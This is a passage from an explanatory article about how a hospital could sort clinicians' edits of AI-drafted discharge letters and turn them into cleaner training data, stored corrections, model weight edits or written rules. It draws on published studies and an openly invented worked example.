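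Jeong and colleagues call each of these an atomic edit, the smallest change that follows from a single intention of the clinician, even if it affects several places in the text. Comparing the two versions word by word is not enough to find atomic edits. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a comparison program found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements in 200 notes. The researchers grouped these into 713 passages and gave the passages 1,340 labels, an average of nearly two each, so passages often mixed more than one kind of change. Splitting feedback also seems to help the model that learns from it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorts chat feedback into necessary fixes, optional refinements and remarks with nothing to learn from, and reports that leaving feedback unsplit lowered performance on all three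 of its evaluations.

An edit is grounded if the information given to the model supports it. The amoxicillin dose is grounded because the chart was among the model's inputs, but the sentence about the daughter is ungrounded, even if it is true, because nothing in those inputs points to her. Training on the edited letter makes its words more probable, given the patient's record. Since the record doesn't indicate when to mention the daughter, the model can only learn that letters of this kind tend to end with a helpful relative, and it may then invent one for the next patient.

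An edit is global rather than personal if other experts would make the same change. Most doctors would restore the word "probable", but many would have kept full sentences. Some edits fall between the two. The eye doctors in *Editing with AI* spent much of their effort adapting generic answers to Indian practice and to what Indian patients expect. Their colleagues in India would probably agree with these edits, while a doctor in Norway might find them wrong. So it is worth recording the group an edit holds for, which may be a country, a hospital or a specialty.

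This question comes after the one about grounding because an edit can be global and still be ungrounded. If every doctor on the ward adds the same fact, but that fact was never in the model's inputs, the edit teaches the model to invent facts.

To find out whether a fault recurs, the hospital has to group edits that look different but have the same cause. Jeong and colleagues searched real edits for common types by having a model describe what the clinician intended, then grouping the descriptions. This isolated the change in meaning better than grouping the notes themselves. The hospital also needs to know how often the fault could have occurred. Twelve wrong doses are a pattern if only thirteen letters mention half-tablets, but they may be unrelated slips if four hundred do.

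A grounded edit that other experts share then goes to the instance level if the fault is isolated and to the pattern level if it recurs. Personal edits stay out of general training, though the system could store them as one doctor's settings. Ungrounded edits stay out too, but somebody should still read them because some carry a strategic signal. The letter keeps the doctor's words even when an edit is left out of training.

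### How common ungrounded edits are

Jeong and colleagues examined 30,000 real encounters from more than 50 specialties in the United States, in which a clinician edited a note drafted by an AI scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and a researcher who checked 20 of the flagged notes by hand found that 80% were true cases, which gives 45.6% (0.57 × 0.80). Because the researcher checked only 20 notes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 52%, and it would be higher if the model missed many ungrounded edits.

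From these notes and earlier research, they derived three axes for describing an edit:

| Axis | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Clinical: a diagnosis, dose, symptom or other medical content | Non-clinical: layout, order, grammar or style |
| Support (clinical edits only) | Grounded: the model's inputs explain the change | Ungrounded: the change rests on knowledge, judgement or preference from elsewhere |
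| Who would make it | Global: most clinicians | Personal: some clinicians, by preference |

Clinicians make five kinds of edits: correcting a factual error, adding something missing, removing something inessential, making a statement more specific, and changing how certain it sounds. The axes don't line up as neatly as the table suggests, since removing a paragraph of patient history changes the clinical content but may still be a matter of taste.

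### What unsorted edits taught three models

Hospitals can't publish real edit pairs, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial set from 5,821 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records. Three fairly small models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each used all the earlier notes to draft the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, then edited each draft in two passes, first matching its medical content to the summary a clinician had written for that patient, then matching the style. The edits are therefore simulated, but the facts they add all come from the clinician's summary. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and judged all of them reasonable.

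The simulated editor lengthened Qwen's drafts from 107 words to 305 on average, mostly because the drafts had left so much out. Unlike the simulated editor, the clinicians whom Cho and colleagues studied removed far more text than they added, although they were editing notes from clinic visits. Adding more text creates more opportunities for ungrounded content, so the experiment may exaggerate the damage that ordinary edits would do.

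GPT-5.5 also served as the tagger, which lists the atomic edits in each pair and places them on the three axes. A filter then reverts the unsuitable edits by removing added text, restoring deleted text, and changing replaced wording back to the draft's. Reverting single edits keeps the rest of the note for training. At the rate estimated for real notes, discarding every note with an ungrounded edit would remove nearly half of them. Cleaning summaries before training is an older idea. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) tested it on 100 training examples from which people had removed the unsupported facts by hand.

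The researchers fine-tuned each model on the raw edited summaries and, separately, on filtered ones. They measured agreement with clinicians using MEDCON, which compares the medical terms in two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. They first removed from the clinicians' summaries anything the notes didn't support, so that a model would get no credit for guessing it correctly. They measured accuracy on a five-point scale.

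Training on the raw edits raised agreement and lowered accuracy in all three models:

| Model | MEDCON before | MEDCON after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

A hospital that looked only at agreement with its clinicians would have released all three models. Agreement also rose, and all three measures of support in the notes also fell for every model, when the researchers trained the models on summaries that clinicians had written without an AI draft. So the problem isn't specific to editing. Clinicians know things that the notes don't contain, and a model trained to imitate their texts learns to include details the notes don't support.

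Filtering out the ungrounded edits kept most of the gain. Gemma's agreement was 0.355, almost as high as with raw edits, and its accuracy rose to about 3.2, well above where it had started. For Qwen, the researchers also reverted only some of the ungrounded edits, chosen at random:

| Ungrounded edits reverted | MEDCON | Accuracy (1–5) | Support in the notes (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.253 | 3.4 | 0.900 |
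| 0% | 0.380 | 1.9 | 0.753 |
| 30% | 0.382 | 2.2 | 0.783 |
| 50% | 0.372 | 2.4 | 0.811 |
| 75% | 0.376 | 2.7 | 0.828 |
| 100% | 0.371 | 3.3 | 0.880 |

Ungrounded edits thus contributed almost nothing to the agreement and caused most of the loss in accuracy. Jeong and colleagues rightly conclude from the steady improvement that filtering is worthwhile even if the tagger misses some edits. But reverting the last quarter of the ungrounded edits produced the largest gain. Reverting 75% of them recovered little more than half of the accuracy that reverting all of them did, so a careless tagger loses much of the benefit.

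Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for 10 admissions without knowing which model had produced them. In 8 of the 10, they found the untrained model's summary better grounded than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The summary from a model trained only on grounded edits was better than the untrained model's in 3 cases, equal in 6 and worse in 1. When the filter also removed personal edits, the trained model's summary was better in 5, equal in 1 and worse in 4. Ten admissions are enough to support the finding about raw edits, which matches the automatic scores, but too few to show which filter is better.

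### How far a program can do the sorting

The researchers compared the tagger's labels with clinicians' labels on each axis. For grounding, they used labels from *VeriFact* (2025), in which clinicians had checked 13,290 statements about 100 patients against the patients' records.

| Question | Tagger agrees with experts | Experts agree unanimously |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or not? | 75% (18 of 24) | 84% |
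| Grounded or not? | 78% (117 of 150, for Gemma's drafts) | 63% |
| Global or personal? | 52% (13 of 25) | 64% |

The third figure is close to chance, since the tagger had marked 13 of the 25 edits as global and 12 as personal. The researchers had deliberately included many unusual edits, such as style changes tagged as ones most clinicians would make. Agreement might be higher in ordinary use, where most style changes are plainly personal. Still, the training results cast doubt on the tags too. For Qwen and Llama, also removing the edits tagged as personal reduced the gain in agreement with clinicians, so some of those edits were probably useful to everyone.

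Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 agreed on whether to keep or revert an edit in about 82% of cases when they considered only grounding, and in about 70% when personal edits also had to be removed. The choice of tagger affected training results even when filtering only for grounding. With Claude Opus 4.8 as tagger and filter, Qwen's accuracy after training was about 2.9 instead of 3.3.

A program can therefore make a first selection by grounding, with people checking a sample, but it should not decide alone which edits are personal. A hospital has better evidence of which ones are, because it knows who made each edit. It can count how many doctors make the same change to similar drafts and how many leave such drafts unchanged. It can also show one draft to several doctors when a case is doubtful. The three nurse practitioners who judged each edit were unanimous on only 16 of 25, so some cases will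 remain doubtful.

### One hundred edits from the discharge letters

The invented hospital collects 60 edited letters and splits the changes into 100 atomic edits. Sorting them by hand gives this result:

| What the doctors changed | Edits | Grounded | Shared by other doctors | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses for half-tablets | 12 | Yes | Yes | Pattern level |
| "Diagnosed with" to "suspected", as in the notes | 15 | Yes | Yes | Pattern level |
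| Medicines as a list, not a paragraph | 6 | Does not apply | Yes | Pattern level |
| Unrelated slips, such as the wrong knee | 12 | Yes | Yes | Instance level |
| How much past history to include | 6 | Yes | No | Left out, or one doctor's settings |
| Abbreviations, word choice, order of problems | 24 | Does not apply | No | Left out, or one doctor's settings |
| Blood results from the morning of discharge | 14 | No | Yes | Strategic level |
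| What relatives said, or the doctor's own judgement | 8 | No | Varies | Stays in the letter only |
| Statements that contradict the chart | 3 | No | Unclear | Back to the doctor |

Of the 100 edits, 33 go to the pattern level, 12 to the instance level and 14 to the strategic level. Another 38 stay out of general training, and 3 go back to the doctors who made them, because either the letter or the chart is wrong and a patient may be at risk. If the hospital had fine-tuned its model on the signed letters without sorting the edits, it would have trained the model on 25 edits that the model could not have made from its inputs and 30 that suit only some doctors.

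The same numbers can be used to estimate the effect of the tagger's mistakes. Of the 70 clinical edits, 45 are grounded and 25 are not. A tagger that is right 78% of the time on both kinds would keep about 35 of the grounded edits and 5 or 6 of the others. The ungrounded share would fall from 36% to about 14%, a useful improvement, though 10 good corrections would be lost. But suppose that a tagger with 52% accuracy then has to remove the 30 personal edits from the 75 that are grounded or purely a matter of style. It would keep about 23 of the 45 shared edits and 14 of the 30 personal ones. The hospital would lose nearly half of its useful corrections, and the personal share would fall only from 40% to 38%.

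### When an ungrounded edit shows that an input is missing

The 14 edits about blood results were all needed because the system drafts the letters overnight, before the laboratory reports the last blood tests in the morning. Training on the doctors' edits cannot teach the model to predict a test result, and the filter would revert the edits and leave no sign of the problem. Together, the edits show that the system lacks an input, which makes them a strategic correction even though no doctor complained about the design.

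AI scribes have the same weakness. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that most of them can't read the patient's chart, so they can't check the spelling of a name against it. Several of the clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed asked for a scribe that could read the chart. Others had begun to say missing information aloud for the software. When a patient points at a rash, for example, one clinician says that it is on the right arm.

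Some ungrounded edits rely on information that no new input could supply. The daughter's promise to help with the tablets, for example, is in no database, so the draft can only include space for the doctor to add it. To distinguish these edits from ones that reveal a missing input, the hospital can check each edit against exactly what the model received and against everything the hospital has on record. If only the full record supports an edit, an input is missing. If neither supports it, the doctor either knew something that nobody had written down or made a mistake.

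A check against the full record alone would find the morning's potassium result, mark the edit as grounded and pass it on for training, and the model would learn to make up potassium results. The opposite error is also possible. Jeong and colleagues warn that MIMIC-III may lack some notes the clinicians had, so some edits in their experiment may only appear ungrounded.

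## Fixing single cases

Twelve of the hospital's 100 edits corrected mistakes unrelated to one another, such as a letter that named the wrong knee. After a doctor fixes such a letter, the same mistake may return in the patient's next letter or in a letter about a very similar patient. To prevent this, the hospital can correct the record that the model reads, save the correction for retrieval in similar cases, or edit the model weights that store the wrong fact.

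### Correcting the record as well as the letter

Suppose the model took the 5 mg dose of bisoprolol from an old clinic letter, written before a cardiologist halved the dose. The chart gives the right dose, but the patient's record contains both documents, so the model may make the same mistake at the next admission. A lasting repair takes four steps:

1. The doctor corrects the letter, and the hospital replaces any copy that has already gone out.
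2. Somebody traces the wrong dose to its source in what the model received.
3. They mark that source as out of date, so that the system stops passing it to the model as current.
4. They have the model draft the letter again and check that the error has gone.

Leaving the old clinic letter out of the model's input once, without taking the third step, may fix the problem for only one turn. Smith (2026), in *Interview with Minji Park*, reports a test of this shortcut. Park, a doctoral student, and two co-authors used 44 conversations in which a user states a value and later replaces it. They either deleted the outdated line from the text given to the model for one turn, or retracted it in the stored state from which a program assembles that text. On that turn, the two methods gave the same accuracy (65.9% with Mistral-7B, for example). On the next turn, the deleted line came back in 31 of the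 44 conversations and the retracted line in none. The zero follows almost by definition, since the program no longer had the line to include. The 31 cases are more informative because they show how often a repair that looked complete lasted only one turn.

Sometimes the second step finds no source, because the model misread the chart or made up the dose. In those cases the record is already right, so changing it can't help.

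### Saving a correction and finding it again

A correction store keeps corrections outside the model and adds them to its input when they seem relevant. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version built around the language model GPT-3. In one example, a user asks for a word similar to "good", and the model answers that "wood" sounds like it. The user replies that "similar to" means "with a similar meaning". To give this correction, the user has to notice that the model misread the question but doesn't need to know the right answer. The program saves the question and the reply. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the program finds the saved question and attaches the reply to the new one, and the model gives a synonym.

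To find the saved question, the program uses similarity search. A second, smaller model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists $a$ and $b$ are is the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of both lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The program takes the closest saved case and uses it only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. For its word questions, MemPrompt used a threshold of 0.9.

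To see what the threshold does, suppose the hospital has saved the correction "half a tablet is half the strength on the packet" for the chart line "Bisoprolol 5 mg tablets, take half in the morning". Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but in this example each has two, and the saved line's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). All the vectors here have length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For the first new line below, that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

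| New line on a chart | Embedding | Similarity | Does the correction apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisoprolol 5 mg tablets, half every morning | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | Yes |
| Bisoprolol 5 mg tablets, one in the morning | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | No |
| Warfarin 5 mg tablets, half at night | (1, 0) | 0.80 | Yes |
| Paracetamol 500 mg tablets, two if needed | (0, 1) | 0.60 | No |

At a threshold of 0.95, the system retrieves the correction for the first line only, and the warfarin dose may go wrong again. At 0.75, it retrieves the correction for both half-tablet lines, but also for the patient who takes a whole tablet of bisoprolol. No threshold gives the right result for all four lines, because the whole tablet of bisoprolol resembles the saved case more than the half-tablet of warfarin does. The system compares whole lines, although a single word determines whether the correction applies.

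The wording of the saved correction can limit the damage from a false match. A model that retrieves "half a tablet is half the strength" can disregard it when the chart lists one tablet, and MemPrompt leaves this judgement to GPT-3. If the store contained only "write 2.5 mg", a false match might halve a patient's dose. A strict matching threshold also seems wise in medicine, because a false match adds a new error to a correct letter, while a missed match leaves an error that doctors already know to look for.

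Madaan and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. The share of word questions that the model interpreted correctly rose from 37% to 98%. Pasting in as many recent corrections as would fit, without searching, reached 80% and cost about three times as much. These questions were easy for retrieval because there were only five kinds (requests for a synonym, an antonym, a homophone, a definition or an example sentence), so a few corrections covered nearly everything that came later. On unscrambling words, searching did no better than pasting (90% against 91%).

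Moral judgements were harder, because the same correction can apply to situations that share no words. For example, filling in a false time sheet and telling parents you are studying when you are at a party are both cases of lying to authority. Accuracy was 34.4% without a store and 38.5% with ordinary similarity search. It rose to 45.2% when another model first guessed the correction and the program searched with that guess.

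### Stored pronunciations

A correction doesn't have to consist of words. Singh, Singh and Mathur (2026), in *FlowEdit*, built a store for software that reads text aloud and mispronounces names such as Siobhan. The user supplies a recording of the right pronunciation. The program then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the numbers $c$ that represent the text inside the model:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \; \lVert \mathrm{Mel}(g(c + \delta)) - \mathrm{Mel}(y) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

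Here $g$ is the speech model, whose weights stay fixed, $y$ is the recording, and $\mathrm{Mel}$ turns a sound into a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment. The first term makes the chart of the model's output match the chart of the recording, and the second keeps the change small. Only the numbers for the mispronounced name may change. After about 15 seconds, the program saves $\delta^*$ under the name's embedding.

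Singh and colleagues tested this on 312 names from 18 language families. Without corrections, the software got 42.5% of the speech sounds in these names wrong.

| Measure | FlowEdit | Fine-tuning | Fixed word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the corrected names | 3.1% | 8.2% | 18.7% |
| Errors in ordinary speech (4.1% before) | 4.1% | 15.3% | 4.1% |
| Drift after 200 corrections | 0.1 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
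| Errors in unseen forms of a corrected word | 8.4% | not reported | 36.4% |

Drift measures unwanted change and has no stated unit. A fixed list of pronunciations doesn't drift either, because it doesn't change the model. FlowEdit's advantage over such a list is therefore its accuracy, especially on word forms that nobody had corrected. If the user corrected only "Linux", the list has no entry for "Linux's", but the two embeddings are close enough for FlowEdit to find the correction.

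FlowEdit softens the threshold by multiplying each retrieved correction by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the similarity, so weak matches have little effect. When Singh and colleagues removed this scaling, corrections affected unrelated words, and errors in ordinary speech rose from 4.1% to 5.8%. The model's weights had not changed, so fixed weights alone don't guarantee that a system will preserve its old behaviour.

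The store also becomes less accurate as it grows. Each retrieval blends the saved corrections, giving the most similar ones the most weight, and many weak matches together dilute the right one. The error on corrected names was stable up to about 500 entries, then rose to 3.7% at 1,000, 5.2% at 5,000 and 6.8% at 10,000. Singh and colleagues obtained the larger figures by filling the store with artificial entries, and they recommend splitting a store of more than 5,000 entries by language or subject.

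### A store in a hospital

CataractBot, a chatbot that answers questions about cataract surgery at an eye hospital in Bangalore, uses its experts' corrections in much the same way. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and Sachdeva, 2024) describes the system and a trial with 55 people. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports on a later, longer deployment, in which 318 patients and relatives sent 1,992 messages over 24 weeks.

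The chatbot answers immediately from a collection of texts that the hospital has approved, and marks its answer as unverified. A doctor, or a coordinator for questions about appointments and insurance, then says whether the answer is "accurate and complete". If it isn't, the expert types a correction, and the chatbot merges it with its first answer and sends the result to the patient. A senior surgeon decides which corrected answers to add to the collection. The surgeon approved about 71% of the answers reviewed. Half of those were edited by the surgeon before approval, for example to replace a particular date or staff member with wording that would suit any patient.

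Experts marked 65.60% of the answers as accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four, a rise of 19.02 percentage points, which the paper misreports as 19.02%. The chatbot also answered "I don't know" less often, which would be expected if the corrections were filling gaps in the collection. But the deployment had no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from easier questions or less strict experts rather than from the corrections.

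Some corrections did not belong in the collection. When a patient asked which lens the surgeon would use, the expert's reply was true only of that patient, so storing it would have misled the next patient who asked. Experts had little incentive to answer such questions, because doing so did not save them work later. They left 25% of questions about appointments and other practical matters unverified, compared with 1.3% of medical questions, though a rush of repeated questions on the day before surgery accounted for much of this.

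Experts also disagreed. One doctor approved the advice that patients could wash their hair 10 days after surgery, another changed it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added the second version to the collection without removing the first. The chatbot then answered "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and each doctor kept correcting it to their own preference. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each expert a separate part of the collection. That would stop the repeated corrections, but patients of different doctors would still get different advice, and someone would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

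### Changing the weights that hold one fact

Researchers use weight editing to try to change a fact inside a model. Training spreads what a model learns over billions of weights, so they first had to find where a fact is stored. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues did this by running a model three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model correctly continued with "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and "Seattle" became less probable. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the numbers from the first run at a single point inside the model. If this made "Seattle" more probable again, that point mattered for the fact.

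Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. A model processes text in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. Restoring the original value at one location in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those percentage points. Most of this effect came from the part of the layer that multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, $W$.

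Their editing method, ROME, treats this matrix as a lookup table. The numbers that stand for the subject are the key $k_*$, and the output $Wk_*$ carries what the model associates with it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model say "Paris", then changes the matrix so that the key leads to it:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

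Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The edit uses the matrix $C$, which summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, to affect other facts as little as possible.

The outputs for other keys still shift, however. If we ignore $C$ and take keys of length 1, the output for another key $k$ shifts by $(k_* \cdot k)(v_* - Wk_*)$. A subject whose key overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.1 therefore gets a tenth of the change. One such shift may not matter, but 1,000 shifts of this size in random directions would typically add up to about three times one full edit (0.1 × √1000), enough to overwrite a fact nobody meant to change.

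*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which reduces the problem by calculating the changes for many facts together and spreading them over several layers. After 10,000 edits to the model GPT-J, 96.7% of the new facts passed the test, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the edits one by one.

### How edited facts fail

Editing one fact in a model often fails to update the facts that depend on it. When a footballer joins a new club, for example, the player's league changes too, and perhaps the country of residence. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether such related facts were updated after about 4,000 edits. They counted only edits that had worked and related facts that the model had known beforehand. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and a third method averaged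 only 38% to 66% accuracy on the related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, beating ROME by 29 percentage points on LLaMA. This result favours correction stores, which also add text to the prompt.

Edits also damage one another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied up to 2,000 edits in a row with MEMIT and found that the model's recall of neighbouring facts steadily worsened. The model also forgot some earlier edits, though with ROME it forgot almost three times as many.

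The published success rates were themselves too high. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six methods to correct questions that a model had answered wrongly, and tested each correction under realistic conditions. The average success rate was 38.5%, while earlier tests had given about 96%. They then changed the conditions one at a time. For single ROME edits to Llama-3-8b, the result fell like this:

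| Test condition, added to those above | Success of ROME |
|---|---|
| Earlier practice | 98.5% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.0% |
| The model continues from its own words, not from the right answer | 85.1% |
| A partly right answer no longer earns partial credit | 78.3% |
| The model has to end the answer itself | 55.6% |

The third row removes teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the right answer word by word and the model predicts only the next word. The last row matters because earlier tests cut the output off at the length of the right answer, so they missed later errors that a doctor would see. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

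After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate was about 10%. ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most 0.2% of the edits. A restricted form of fine-tuning succeeded on 40.5%, but it ruined most of the unrelated facts. GRACE, which keeps its corrections in a separate module, preserved the unrelated facts perfectly but applied only about 2% of the corrections. Its matching seems to have been far too strict. Even for a single edit, putting an instruction before the question cut GRACE's score from 99.6% to 3.6%.

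Yang and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion weights and methods published by 2024, so newer methods might do better. The results from 2026 are mixed. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 edits to a model with each of three recent methods, then had it choose between the old answer and the new one. With RLEdit, the model gave the new answer to 72.5% of open questions but chose it only 41.9% of the time, not far above the unedited model's 33.7%. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time, so that method seems to change more than the wording, but the model's general abilities declined as edits accumulated.

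Gu and colleagues also replaced each edited fact with a false one and then edited the true one back in. AlphaEdit's score fell from 79.4% to 56.8%. This suggests a problem for medicine, where an expert may well have to correct an earlier correction, for instance when a guideline changes twice.

The method proposed in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) beat its rivals on Llama-3.1-8B for up to 20 consecutive edits, with a score of 67.3%, but its score fell to 59.2% at 40. *HiEdit* (2026), which chooses different layers for different facts, is more encouraging. It gives examples of early and recent edits that still produced the right answer after 20,000 edits, when the output of other methods had often collapsed. If HiEdit also passed a test like that of Gu and colleagues, weight editing would become much more attractive.

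### How far a single fix reaches

For now, the hospital has little reason to edit the model's weights. A wrong dose in one patient's letter isn't something the model learned in training, and when the model has learned a wrong fact, a line in the prompt is easier to inspect and withdraw than a weight edit. The hospital should correct the record when it is wrong, and store the correction when the same case is likely to come back.

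Cases recur much more often in some systems than in others. CataractBot's patients all had the same operation and asked many of the same questions, so one stored answer could serve dozens of them. In Tablan and colleagues' banking tasks, corrections helped mainly when the same task returned. Most discharge letters differ more from one another, and a stored note that one patient's letter named the wrong knee will probably never help anyone else.

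A fix for a single case may not carry over to other cases of the same mistake, as the stopped medicines show. Suppose the pharmacist stores a correction saying that one letter should mention the ibuprofen that the ward stopped. A similarity search will probably find this correction for the next patient who had to stop ibuprofen, but miss it for one who had to stop metformin, a diabetes drug. Each further medicine would need its own correction, unless someone works out what the corrections have in common.

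## Turning corrections into written rules

A written rule can cover a whole class of cases without changing the model's weights. It pairs a condition with an action. For example, "if the ward stopped a medicine, list it in the letter" applies to any stopped medicine, including metformin and ibuprofen. The condition is the hard part to write because it determines which cases the correction applies to.

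### How forty letters become one rule

The hospital starts with a group of corrections that share a cause, such as the stopped medicines missing from the pharmacist's forty letters. Some corrections shouldn't become rules. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes how a team at Microsoft turns reviewers' comments on AI-written code into rules. The engineer who receives a comment asks whether the mistake would plausibly recur in a different context, and a typo fails that test.

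Somebody then writes the rule as a condition and an action. A first version might be "If the ward stopped a medicine during the stay, list it under 'Stopped medicines'." The hospital tests this on cases where it knows the right result, including some that look similar but should have a different result. A second version applies only if the patient took the medicine before admission and no longer takes it at discharge.

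| Known case | Right result | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen, taken at home, stopped for failing kidneys | List | List | List |
| Antibiotic drip, begun and finished in hospital | Leave out | List (wrong) | Leave out |
| Metformin, paused for a scan and restarted | Leave out | List (wrong) | Leave out |
| Penicillin, begun in hospital, stopped because of a rash | List | List | Leave out (wrong) |

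The second version corrects two mistakes but introduces a worse one, because the family doctor might prescribe penicillin again. The pharmacist approves the rule only after adding "or the ward stopped it because of a harmful reaction". A program can count the cases a rule gets wrong, but someone with medical knowledge has to think of the penicillin case first.

The hospital can store the approved rule in three forms. An instruction is text that the model reads before it drafts each letter. It suits rules that need judgement, but the model may not apply it every time. A query asks a database for certain records, here every medicine on the admission list that is missing from the discharge list. A program computes the result. For the half-tablets, it would multiply the strength on the packet by the number of tablets, which gives 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 mg. This calculation gives the right dose for all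 four chart lines that no similarity threshold could separate. A program that halved the dose wherever it found the word "half" would also wrongly halve "Levothyroxine 100 micrograms, one tablet half an hour before breakfast".

The Microsoft team records each rule's scope, reason and date, along with the comment that prompted it. Over four weeks, the team went from 5 general rules to 18. Aggarwal and Ghalaty report that nine kinds of mistake did not recur in 74 "session-exposures" after the relevant rules were added. But there were only 11 sessions, and the count includes every later session for each mistake, whether or not the mistake could have come up. Only four sessions were mainly about writing code, and there was no comparison group, so the result is encouraging but weak.

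### Programs written from corrections

Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report a larger test in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*. Their system, FD-SCoPE, answers questions about a table of 159 records from trials of immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Many questions depend on information that has no column in the table, such as which platinum drug a treatment included. The system finds the relevant trials with a query, then derives the missing value with a short program. If it has no suitable program, a language model works out the value row by row.

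When an expert corrects derived values, FD-SCoPE groups the corrections by family (the kind of value in question) and by the column they come from. A model then writes a program that reproduces them, with a one-sentence summary for a clinician to check. If there are at least six distinct values, the system withholds 30% of them from the model. It accepts the program only if the program matches at least 90% of the values the model was given and 90% of those withheld. With 20 distinct values, for example, the model would be given 14, and the program would have to match at least 13 of those and all 6 of the others. The model has up to four attempts.

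The researchers tested this on 1,500 questions from 31 families. For 299 of the questions, they gave the system the reference answers in place of an expert's corrections, and the system used these to produce 24 programs and 72 stored queries. They then asked it the other 1,201 questions. Their main measure was F1, or $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of returned values that are right and recall $R$ is the share of right values that the system returned.

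| Measure on the unseen questions | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 77.9% | 84.9% |
| Questions with every row right | 67.1% | 75.8% |
| Single values right | 84.6% | 92.6% |
| Single values right, for trials left out of the corrections | 84.1% | 90.5% |

The last row comes from a second run, in which the corrections covered only half of the trials. Memorised answers could not have helped with the other half, so the gain there must come from rules. Accuracy on those trials was only 1.4 percentage points higher, at 91.9%, when the corrections covered them too.

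The programs seem to account for all of the improvement, because the system found the right trials exactly as well as before, and that is the step the stored queries should help with. In a separate test on questions about recorded columns, a bank of 200 expert-approved question-and-query pairs raised the share of exactly right answers from 56.0% to 62.0%. With half of the bank, the share rose only to 57.7%, so stored queries may help only in large numbers.

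Most of the improvement came from a few families. F1 rose from 21.0% to 93.1% for dosing schedules and from 56.0% to 88.8% for platinum drugs, while 20 of the 31 families changed by less than one percentage point. One family stayed at zero because its questions don't make clear which column they refer to, and correcting the answers can't fix that.

Another family collapsed. The system had answered all 17 questions about anti-VEGF agents (drugs that stop tumours from growing blood vessels) perfectly. After the corrections it reused a program learned for a neighbouring family, and F1 fell from 100% to 5.9%. The overall average hardly shows this, because the loss came to only

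$$\frac{17}{1201} \times (100 - 5.9) \approx 1.3$$

percentage points. Without it, F1 would have risen by 8.3 points instead of 7.0, and either figure looks like a success. Counting questions gives a better warning. F1 improved on 176 questions and fell on 33, and at least 16 of those 33 were about anti-VEGF agents.

The acceptance test was unlikely to catch this, because the withheld values came from the family the program was written for. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert has to approve every learned rule, although in the experiment the system marked a program as approved as soon as it passed the test. Expert approval may not be enough either, because a clinician who reads an accurate summary of a program that works in its own family would probably approve it. She would also need to see which other questions the program will answer, just as the pharmacist needed to see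 the antibiotic drip.

No clinician used the system in this study, and the simulated corrections were never wrong. The experiment therefore shows that good corrections can become reusable rules, but not how much work the corrections would take or what happens when experts make mistakes.

### Describing an error in words

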